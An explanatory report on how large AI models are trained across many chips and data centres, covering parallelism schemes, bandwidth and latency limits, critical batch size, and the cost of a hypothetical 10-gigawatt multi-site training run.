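# Distributed training of large AI models and what breakthroughs in it would do to forecasts of AI progress

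## How a large model is trained on many machines

Distributed training means training one AI model on many chips at once. Developers of large language models need it because no single chip has enough memory to hold such a model during training or enough speed to finish in a reasonable time. The chips must keep exchanging results while they work, so developers have usually put them in one building and connected them with very fast cables. Some companies now spread a single training run over several data centres, and smaller groups have trained models on computers that belong to many owners and are connected through the internet.

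Forecasters tie progress in AI to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The compute available to one run depends on how many chips can work on it together. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, an older forecast from the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how fast runs can grow on the assumption that nobody finds an efficient way to train across scattered machines. If somebody does, those estimates may be too low.

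How much breakthroughs in distributed training would change forecasts of AI progress depends mostly on which input is scarcest for the largest runs. If it is electric power at one site, joining sites directly raises the limit on run size. If it is chips or money, joining sites helps much less, since a run over ten sites needs at least as many chips as the same run at one. Two analyses from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, suggest small effects in the near term. *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that pooled internet runs are growing about twentyfold a year, but still judges them unlikely to match the leading companies' compute before the decade ends.

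### One training step

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, pieces of about three quarters of an English word. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes a group of text sequences and predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass works back from the errors, layer by layer, to compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how much a small change in it would change the error. A chip's memory holds only part of a batch at a time, so in the third phase the chip repeats both passes on successive mini-batches and adds up the gradients. After the whole batch has been processed, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes) adjusts the parameters.

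A batch typically holds 1 to 10 million tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, used about 3.2 million. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, making the batch larger only slightly reduces the number of updates that training needs.

Avesani and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters, on one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most training runs). The GPU could hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens at once, so it processed each batch of 524,288 tokens as 16 mini-batches before updating the model. They measured a speed of 105,000 tokens a second, so one update takes about five seconds.

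The arithmetic in all this is easy to count. For one token, each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, derives the rest: the backward pass takes two more operations per parameter to find the gradient for a layer's inputs and another two to find the gradient for the parameter itself. That makes six, and so

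training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 1.9 years. A thousand such chips would need 17 hours if they lost no time communicating or waiting for one another.

The rule goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, counts computation the same way. Both leave out part of the work of attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the omitted part equals n/(12d) of the part counted, where n is the length of a sequence in tokens and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). When both are 8,192,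 the omission is about 8%. With sequences of 131,072 tokens and the same width, it exceeds the part counted, so the rule is a poor guide for very long texts. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the parameter count should include only the parameters active for a given token, as it does in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

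### What the machines send one another

Engineers divide this work in four main ways, and large runs combine several of them.

In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. When the
replicas have finished the batch, they add up their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps them identical. They communicate only once per update, exchanging one number per parameter.

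A model of 100 billion parameters occupies 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training often needs four to ten times that much memory, so a full copy may not fit on one GPU. One solution is to keep data parallelism but split the stored parameters across the group, with each GPU fetching the missing ones as it needs them. Avesani and colleagues estimate that this version transfers about 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its activations, the intermediate values for every token, to the GPU with the next layers, and later receives the matching gradients. GPUs with later layers are idle until the first activations reach them. Engineers shorten the wait by splitting mini-batches into smaller pieces, which changes the timing of the transfers but not the total amount of data.

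Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across GPUs, which must add their results together before continuing. This happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, eight GPUs perform a 50-megabyte summation every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* that these summations, unlike those in data parallelism, usually cannot run while the GPU computes.

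Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Each token's values travel to the GPU with the chosen expert and back in both the forward and backward passes. Every GPU may need to send data to every other, and the traffic pattern changes with the text.

Data and tensor parallelism sum values across machines with an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every machine holding the same total. The usual method connects the machines in a ring. Each of the p machines cuts its M bytes of data into p pieces, and the machines pass pieces round the ring, adding as they go, until each machine holds one finished piece of the total. A second trip round the ring gives every machine all the finished pieces. Each machine sends 2(p − 1)/p × M bytes, which is less than 2M however many machines take part. If each machine instead sent all its data directly to every other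 machine, it would send (p − 1) × M bytes.

A ring involves more waiting as machines are added, because p machines need 2(p − 1) rounds, one after another. For 1,000 machines, that is 1,998 rounds. If each round took 50 milliseconds, as it might over the internet, the rounds alone would take about 100 seconds. Machines arranged in a tree need only about 20 rounds for the same job, though traffic concentrates near the root.

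The table uses the ring formula to compare the four forms. It starts from the payloads that Avesani and colleagues give for the 12-layer GPT-2 model on eight GPUs, scaled up to one full update of 524,288 tokens. The expert row is calculated as if every layer had experts and each token went to one expert per layer.

| Form | What a GPU sends | How often | Sent per GPU per update |
|---|---|---|---|
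| Data | Gradient for the whole model | Once per update | 0.45 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations forward, their gradients back | Once each way per mini-batch | 1.6 GB |
| Expert | Token values to the chosen experts and back | Four exchanges per layer per mini-batch | 4.2 GB |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | Four all-reduces per layer per mini-batch | 68 GB |

Tensor parallelism produces about 150 times as much traffic as data parallelism here. The order of the other rows is less certain, because gradient traffic grows with the number of parameters, while pipeline traffic per token grows only with the model's width. In a much larger model, gradient traffic can exceed pipeline traffic. Li and colleagues found that tensor parallelism still accounted for more than 99% of the traffic they measured in GPT models of 39 to 145 billion parameters.

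Even data parallelism, the lightest form, loses time to communication. When Avesani and colleagues used it on seven GPUs connected by 10-gigabit-per-second links, throughput rose 4.7-fold instead of sevenfold, and the all-reduce took about a quarter of each step. In production jobs on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, Li and colleagues found that communication took 20% to 55% of each step's time, depending on the model.

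### How fast the links are

The links available to a training run differ in speed by a factor of more than 100,000. The fastest links connect GPUs within one server or rack. NVIDIA, the main maker of training chips, gives a preliminary figure of 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU within a 72-GPU rack of its Rubin generation, or 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction. For traffic that leaves the rack, it lists 1.6 terabits (0.2 terabytes) per second per GPU.

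Many chips share the connection between sites, so the useful figure is its total capacity. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of data-centre regions. If 100,000 GPUs shared such a link, each would have 160 to 480 gigabits per second, or 10% to 30% of its bandwidth inside the data hall. Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI uses about 60 megabits per second as a typical upload speed.

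The gradient of the 10-billion-parameter model from earlier takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so each participant in a large ring sends close to 40 gigabytes per update.

| Link | Gigabits per second per GPU | Time to send 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Within one rack | 14,400 | 0.02 seconds |
| Between racks in one hall | 1,600 | 0.2 seconds |
| Between regions, shared by 100,000 GPUs | 160–480 | 0.7–2 seconds |
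| Home upload | 0.06 | 89 minutes |

At 4 million tokens per batch, training on 1 trillion tokens takes 250,000 updates. Just sending the gradients over the home connection would take 42 years. The row for linked regions is probably too pessimistic, because an operator can add up the gradients within each site and send only the total over the long link.

Distance also adds delay, which extra cable does not remove. Light in fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, as the AI researcher Ege Erdil points out in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, from the AI news site Transformer. A signal therefore takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Inside a cluster, the delay is a few millionths of a second.

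This determines where each form of parallelism can be used. In the GPT-2 example, tensor parallelism needs a new all-reduce every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds, so over 1,000 kilometres the next one would be due before the first signal had arrived, however much bandwidth the link had. Data parallelism exchanges results only once per update, so it can work over a far slower link. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the usual arrangement, in which tensor parallelism stays inside a server, pipeline parallelism runs between servers, and data parallelism uses whatever links remain. Expert parallelism is also hard to run over long distances. According to *HybridEP* (2025), its traffic is so large and frequent that developers use it almost only inside high-performance clusters.

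Hardware can affect which kinds of parallelism a developer uses. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a split along the length of the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek had GPUs with slower links inside each server, and it trained DeepSeek-V3 without tensor parallelism, relying on pipeline and expert parallelism instead.

### Three settings, and a confusion of names

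Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, sort training runs by how many parties contribute chips and in how many places the chips stand. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is their example of one party in one place. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several data centres. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect, had many contributors in many places. (The fourth combination, many parties who put their chips in one place, is hypothetical.)

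Kryś and colleagues propose "distributed" for a run with one coordinator and several distant sites, and "decentralised" for a run on community-provided chips without a central coordinator. The distinction is useful, but usage varies. Many engineers still use "distributed" for any run on more than one GPU. Epoch AI calls a 10-gigawatt run over linked sites "decentralized", and Transformer uses the word for a company that splits a run among its own data centres. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol had fully met their definition of "decentralised" by 2025. The Agora system of 2026 trained a model on hundreds of contributors' machines, but it still has a central gatekeeper that admits contributors.

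To avoid the clash, this report uses three plainer names. Single-site training keeps every chip on one fast local network. Multi-site training spreads one run over several sites under one operator, usually on dedicated fibre. Internet training joins the computers of many owners over ordinary connections. A multi-site operator owns or rents its machines and can add fibre when a link is too slow. An internet run must work over the connections its contributors already have, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and with machines that may disconnect at any moment.

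## Why adding chips eventually stops shortening a run

A thousand chips can train the 10-billion-parameter model from the last section in 17 hours, but a million chips could not train it a thousand times faster, in about a minute. Training is a sequence of updates, and each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so nobody can compute the gradient for update 5,000 before update 4,999 has finished. Extra chips can only shorten the individual updates.

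Two relations describe how much time there is:

number of updates = training tokens / batch size

time per update = run length / number of updates

The 10-billion-parameter example needs 250,000 updates, so a 90-day run leaves 31 seconds for each. A one-minute run would leave a quarter of a millisecond for the chips to take a whole batch forwards and backwards through every layer and add up the gradients.

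Bigger models need more data, which leaves less time for each update if the run length and batch size are fixed. A common rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study is that a model makes the best use of its training compute when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table applies that rule to 90-day runs with batches of 4 million tokens. The run in the first row is about the size of the largest one known in 2024.

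| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Updates | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion | 3.2 million | 2.4 seconds |
| 2 × 10²⁸ | 13 trillion | 260 trillion | 65 million | 0.12 seconds |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 410 trillion | 8,200 trillion | 2 billion | 0.004 seconds |

A developer could train for longer, but Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods go out of date. The remaining option is to increase the batch size.

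### Critical batch size

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text, because the batch is a random sample. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise. While batches are small, doubling the batch size roughly halves the number of updates needed, so twice as many chips can finish the run in about half the time without increasing the total arithmetic. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens to the batch does little to improve it. The critical batch size marks the transition between these two regimes.

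McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in 2018 with a curve that Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write as

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit).

Here B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size, and D_min is the smallest number of tokens with which the model can reach a given quality. Dividing both sides by B gives the number of updates:

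updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B),

where S_min is the smallest number of updates that any batch size allows.

| Batch size / critical batch size | Tokens, as a multiple of the minimum | Updates, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Increasing the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of updates more than fivefold and uses less than twice as many tokens. Another tenfold increase cuts the updates by just under half and uses 5.5 times as many tokens.

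Bergsma and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras trained about 400 models to find out what sets the critical batch size. The models had 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. The critical batch size is awkward to measure because developers normally lower the learning rate (the size of each step) on a schedule that ends with the last update. They must therefore fix a run's length before they know when it will reach the target loss (loss measures prediction error). To get around this, the team trained with several batch sizes and run lengths, fitted a curve of loss against tokens for each batch size, and used the curves to estimate how many tokens each batch size would need to reach the same loss.

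Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens, and that model size hardly matters once the amount of data is fixed. Earlier work had tied the critical batch size to the loss instead. They report that Zhang and colleagues (2024) got almost the same exponent, 0.47, with a different dataset and learning-rate schedule. The law also fits an older experiment with the language model BERT, for which it gives a critical size of about 12 million tokens. In that experiment, which used LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, doubling the batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens gave no further speed-up.

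The largest of the Cerebras runs used about 550 billion tokens, so applying the law to frontier models requires extrapolation. Extended to 10 trillion tokens, it gives a critical batch of about 100 million tokens. Training at that batch size would take twice the minimum compute. A developer willing to use only 20% more than the minimum could train with a batch of about 20 million tokens.

Even if the batch grows as the square root of the data, a larger run of the same length has less time for each update. If compute rises a hundredfold, the Chinchilla rule calls for ten times as many tokens. That means ten times as many updates in the same three months with a fixed batch, or 3.2 times as many with square-root growth.

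Very small batches do worse in practice with AdamW, the standard optimiser, although the 2018 formula implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the fewest tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) avoids this error by giving model size, batch size and number of updates separate terms in a formula for the loss. Fitted to 246 combinations of these from an existing set of AdamW runs, the formula gives a best batch size that grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.57, whereas Bergsma and colleagues had found a power of 0.38. Schaipp also finds that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span about a factor of four, so a developer can use roughly double the best size with little waste. The fit is less trustworthy on loss itself, because it implies that a big enough model with enough data would predict text perfectly, which is impossible because language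 is unpredictable.

A small test in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) suggests that the Cerebras law may put the critical batch size too low for some training recipes. In runs on 10.4 billion tokens, raising the batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by no more than 0.004. The law puts the critical size for such runs at about 4 million tokens, and by the 2018 formula a batch half that size should have given a visibly higher loss.

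### Optimisers that tolerate larger batches

AdamW scales the step for each parameter separately. A newer optimiser, Muon, works on a whole matrix of parameters and evens out the strength of the update across directions, so that a few do not dominate. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, stay stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW gets worse.

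The main comparison uses a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and 3 trillion tokens of training data. The model scored 74.0% on the knowledge test MMLU when trained with Muon in batches of 75 million tokens, and 73.4% with AdamW in batches of 25 million. Its average coding scores were 61.9% and 62.2%, respectively. With Muon, however, raising the batch size from 25 million to 75 million tokens lowered the score on the harder MMLU-Pro from 58.2% to 55.6%. A second model, with 72 billion parameters, reached a lower loss with Muon in batches of 50 million tokens than with AdamW in batches of 25 million, but scored worse on mathematics.

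This is good evidence that usable batches are now much larger than the few million tokens of GPT-3's day. It is weaker evidence about how much of the gain comes from Muon, because the benchmark comparison includes AdamW only at a batch size of 25 million tokens, and Khona and colleagues did not fit a law for the critical batch size. The design of the models also makes large batches more usable. In a model that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes on average one token in 32, so a batch of 100 million tokens gives it only about 3 million. Only the layers that all tokens share process the full 100 million. In the runs that produced the benchmark scores, the batch size also grew gradually from 2 million tokens, because early in training even a small batch gives a clear enough direction for updating the model.

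Muon also makes it harder to divide work among GPUs, because it needs complete matrices and the usual way of saving memory splits them across GPUs. Khona and colleagues had to write a version that keeps each matrix whole on one GPU.

### Moving data inside and between chips

With the batch size fixed, a developer can still try to speed up each update by splitting its arithmetic across more chips. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out how far this can go.

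Even a single chip sits partly idle when the matrices it multiplies are too small. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-and-add operations a second on one-byte numbers, but its main memory moves only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the chip must do about 300 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes d³ operations and requires reading or writing 3d² numbers, which works out to 300 operations per byte when d is about 900. If d is half that, the arithmetic falls eightfold but the traffic only fourfold, and the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory.

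The same geometry applies between chips. The work in one layer is like a block, with two sides set by the layer's width and the third by the number of tokens. When the block is divided among chips, each chip's arithmetic is proportional to the volume of its piece, and the data it exchanges with other chips is proportional to the surface area. Smaller pieces have more surface per unit of volume, so splitting the work among more chips increases the communication per operation.

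Communication between chips adds little time at first, because a chip can calculate and communicate at the same time. Beyond some number of chips, communication takes longer than the arithmetic and the chips start to idle. Adding chips still shortens the run, but by less. In a typical case, utilisation (the share of a chip's arithmetic speed that the run uses) falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would halve utilisation and give four times the speed.

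How many chips can work efficiently depends on the shape of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that the number is proportional to

batch size × parameters / layers.

Adding layers reduces the number of chips a run can use well, because layers must run one after another, while a larger batch increases it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from past models that the number of layers grows at nearly the same rate as they assume batch size does, so the two effects roughly cancel and the usable number of chips grows in proportion to the parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows as the square of the parameters, and so does the number of chips needed to finish in three months, so at some size a run needs more chips than it can use well.

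In the simulation, utilisation for dense models on H100s drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run reaches about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, this threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The older A100 does slightly better than the H100 on dense models, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did.

### The latency wall

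Past the point where efficiency drops, extra chips add less and less speed. Eventually they add none, because even the smallest message or calculation takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, and they allow 9 microseconds to cover the network as well.

Epoch AI's version of the calculation assumes 120 layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. All of these have to happen in sequence:

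4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds per update.

Three months contain about 1.8 billion such intervals. At 4 million tokens per update, the run processes 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model of about 360 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training that model takes roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. No dense model trained by the same rules could use more compute in three months, regardless of the number of chips.

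The largest possible model is proportional to batch size × run length / (layers × latency), and compute grows with the square of model size. Doubling the batch size therefore quadruples the compute of the largest possible run, as does halving the latency or the number of layers. Runs start to lose efficiency at a smaller size, which also depends on bandwidth. The table gives the simulated size at which this happens for dense runs on H100s under different assumptions. NVLink is NVIDIA's fast connection within a server.

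| Assumption | Efficiency starts to fall at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch grows as tokens to the power 0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batch grows as compute to the power 0.33 | 3 × 10³³ |

In the baseline, batch size grows only as the sixth root of compute. The 0.47 row uses the law from Zhang and colleagues that agrees with the Cerebras result, which moves the limit by two orders of magnitude. The last row uses a faster law from DeepSeek, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. Their model also makes the optimistic assumptions that GPUs never fail and that every expert gets the same number of tokens.

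### What has changed since 2024

The newest chip Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model is the H100, in servers of eight GPUs with 400 gigabits per second per GPU between servers. NVIDIA's Rubin generation puts 72 GPUs on the fast internal network and gives each GPU four times as much bandwidth outside that network. This is a step towards the table's third row. But the chips also do arithmetic faster, and comparing the A100 with the H100 shows that the limit rises only when the links improve by more than the arithmetic does. Newer hardware has probably done less to push back the latency wall. Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

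Larger batches would raise the limits more. The formulas behind both limits assume a batch of 4 million tokens, while Khona and colleagues start from 25 million. Both limits rise with the square of the batch size, so this change alone would multiply them by about 39, to roughly 8 × 10²⁹ and 8 × 10³² FLOP, if the larger batch needs no extra training tokens. It should need few extra tokens. For a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run, which trains on 260 trillion tokens, the Cerebras law gives a critical batch size of over 400 million tokens, though this extrapolates the law to almost 500 times more data than the team tested.

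A limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one site now looks too low. Epoch AI expected runs to reach that size in about three years, but at its growth rate of four to five times a year, getting there from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four years, until late 2028. Cost may well stop the growth before data movement does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

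### What distance adds

These limits are calculated for chips that are close together, but a single site may not have enough electric power for the largest runs, so developers may have to spread the chips across several sites. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimates that a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. A network of sites across the United States could support up to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP if the links between them had enough bandwidth.

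Even then, two sites 1,000 kilometres apart would lose about 5 milliseconds each time they waited for each other's gradients. In the 10-billion-parameter example, with 31 seconds per update, this delay is negligible. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 4 million tokens per batch, it is 4% of the 0.12 seconds available. At 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the delay would be longer than the time available for the whole update.

The delay grows with the number of sites. A dozen sites, as in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, would need 22 rounds to sum their gradients in a ring. If neighbours were 500 kilometres apart, the rounds would take 55 milliseconds, nearly half of the 0.12 seconds per update. Adding chips at each site would raise that share, because more chips shorten the arithmetic but not the delay. A batch of 25 million tokens would cut the share to 7% by stretching the time per update to about 0.75 seconds.

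Over the internet, the delay can exceed the length of the run. In the earlier ring of 1,000 machines, waiting 100 seconds per update would add up to 289 days over 250,000 updates. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but only up to the critical size. The other option is for each replica to make many updates of its own before exchanging results, as in Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method. With one exchange every 100 updates, the 289 days would shrink to about three. DiLoCo also changes the best batch size.

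## The bandwidth needed to link distant data centres

Sites that exchange gradients after every update train just as one large site would, so an operator has little reason to exchange less often if the links are fast enough. The time for one exchange has three parts:

exchange time = data sent / bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km + switching delay.

The first part is the time needed to put the data onto the link, which an operator can shorten by adding fibre. The second is the signal's travel time. Hollow-core fibre, which some high-frequency traders use, would shorten it somewhat, but spending more on anything else would do little to reduce it. The third is the time switches take to turn light into electrical signals and back, which Epoch AI assumes is 28 microseconds per site.

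Suppose an operator splits the earlier 10-billion-parameter run between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. The gradient is 160 gigabits at two bytes per parameter, and each site sends its own to the other. One wavelength of light can carry 800 gigabits per second on current equipment, so a single wavelength would complete the exchange in 0.2 seconds, plus 0.005 seconds of travel. The run has 31 seconds for each update, so the sites would lose less than 1% of their time. Rearranging the formula gives the link that the operator has to buy:

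bandwidth needed = data sent / (time allowed for the exchange − delays).

If the exchange may take 5% of the 31 seconds, about 100 gigabits per second is enough.

With more than two sites, the operator can connect them in a ring. Fibre links carry data in both directions at once, and Epoch AI uses this to halve both the number of rounds in the one-way ring described earlier and the data sent in any one direction. The sites split the gradient into one piece per site, and each site collects a different piece. Partial sums for a piece start on the far side of the ring and travel to its collecting site from both directions, with every site on the way adding its own values. The collecting site then sends the total back out in both directions. For 23 sites, this takes 11 rounds in and 11 out. Each link carries 22/23 of the gradient each way, and the total travel time is about that of one trip round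 the ring.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's October 2025 design tests whether this would work for a training run about 100 times larger than Grok 4's, the largest at the time. The design has 23 sites, although its subtitle mentions a dozen, joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. Each site is next to an existing gas-fired power plant in the eastern United States with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The largest plant, in Maryland, runs only at times of peak demand and produces about 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch AI does not expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them to show that enough spare power exists within reach of such a network.

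Ten gigawatts would run about 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens:

6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

For the batch, Epoch AI extends the Cerebras law for the critical batch size to this amount of data and gets 1.1 billion tokens. The rest follows:

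number of updates = 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time per update = 100 days / 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds.

Epoch AI allows each exchange about 5% of that time, which it rounds to 250 milliseconds. Even if every GPU were idle during the exchanges, the run would take only five days longer than at a single site.

The gradient has 72 trillion values of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). With links of 6 petabits per second, one exchange takes:

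| Part | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the data | 1.15 petabits / 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Travel | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds | 24 ms |
| Switching | 23 sites × about 29 microseconds | 0.7 ms |
| Total | | about 217 ms |

That is 4.6% of the 4.8 seconds. Distance contributes little, since doubling the length of the ring would raise the total only to about 241 milliseconds, or about 5%.

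Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic, but less than the 16 to 48 petabits per second that Meta reports between pairs of its data-centre regions. The servers could also handle this traffic. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, whose network ports have a combined capacity of 44 petabits per second, while its two links to neighbouring sites together need 12.

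### How much the result depends on the model and the batch

The required bandwidth depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below gives the bandwidth calculated from the formula above, with the same GPUs, 100 days and 5% allowance.

| Design | Time per update | Bandwidth needed (petabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.8 s | 5.4 |
| Dense model with 4 trillion parameters | 4.8 s | 0.3 |
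| 20 tokens per active parameter instead of 500 | 10.6 s | 11 |
| Batch of 220 million tokens | 0.95 s | 50 |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | No bandwidth is enough |

A mixture-of-experts model takes a lot of bandwidth to synchronise because the sites exchange gradients for all its parameters, 72 trillion in this case, although each token uses only 4 trillion. A dense model with the same training compute would need about a twentieth of the bandwidth. Epoch AI assumes 500 tokens per active parameter because developers now train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to run. The third row instead uses the Chinchilla ratio, which gives a larger model trained on less text.

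Batch size matters most. Epoch AI sets the batch at the critical size, which uses extra training tokens. A developer who used a batch one-fifth that size to save tokens would have less than a second for each update, and signal travel alone would take up half the time allowed for the exchange. The last row uses what Epoch AI reports as the largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training. At that size, the sites would have 14 milliseconds for the exchange, but the signal would need 24 milliseconds to travel.

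The 1.1 billion token figure also comes from a long extrapolation, to roughly 3,600 times as much text as the largest Cerebras run used. A batch of that size is 11 times the largest that Khona and colleagues report as stable. If batches above a few hundred million tokens waste a lot of compute, linking sites this far apart becomes considerably harder.

A developer could still choose to exceed the 5% allowance. With a batch of 220 million tokens, the 6-petabit network would lengthen the run from 100 days to about 123. The actual delay should be smaller, because a site can send the gradients for the last layers while it is still computing those for the earlier ones.

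### What the network would cost

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, most of it for digging. Laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, based on a 2023 survey of American broadband builders. One pair of fibres carries 64 wavelengths of 800 gigabits per second, or 51 terabits per second in each direction, so a 6-petabit link needs about 120 pairs. The cable adds $6,700 per kilometre. Over 4,800 kilometres, digging and cable together cost $290 million. Another $120 million buys about 240 switches for each site, at roughly $20,000 each.

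The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the GPU racks about $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total. The building figure uses an average price of $11.7 million per megawatt of IT capacity, meaning power that reaches the computing equipment. The 10 gigawatts also cover cooling and electrical losses, so Epoch AI divides by 1.35 before applying the price, which gives 7.4 gigawatts and $87 billion. A note in the article uses 7.7 gigawatts instead, which gives the published $90 billion. Applying the price to all 10 gigawatts would give $117 billion and make the network an even smaller share of the total.

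At 2026 prices, the network would be several times more expensive. The ordinary cost of digging has risen only a little, to a median of $18 per foot ($59,000 per kilometre) in the Fiber Broadband Association's latest survey. High-capacity routes built for AI companies seem to cost much more. FiberLight (2026) is spending $350 million on about 1,400 miles of new network in West Texas, or $155,000 per kilometre. At that rate, Epoch AI's ring would cost about $750 million.

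The largest omission is the optical modules that put data onto each wavelength and read it at the other end. A 6-petabit link needs 7,500 wavelengths in each direction. Each module both sends and receives, so the link needs 7,500 modules at each end, and the 23 links of the ring need 345,000. Cignal AI's *800G Coherent Pluggable Shipments to Exceed $1B Revenue in 2026* (2025) forecasts sales of just over 200,000 long-distance 800-gigabit modules, which suggests a price of around $5,000 each. At that price, the ring's modules would cost about $1.7 billion, four times Epoch AI's figure for the entire network.

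The switch count may also be too low. Two links of 7,500 wavelengths would occupy every port on the 240 switches at a site, leaving none for the site's own servers. Adding ports for the servers could double the number of switches.

| Item | Epoch AI's estimate | With 2026 prices and the missing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre in the ground | $290 million | $750 million |
| Switches | $120 million | $120–240 million |
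| Long-distance optical modules | Not included | $1.7 billion |
| Network | $410 million | $2.6–2.7 billion |

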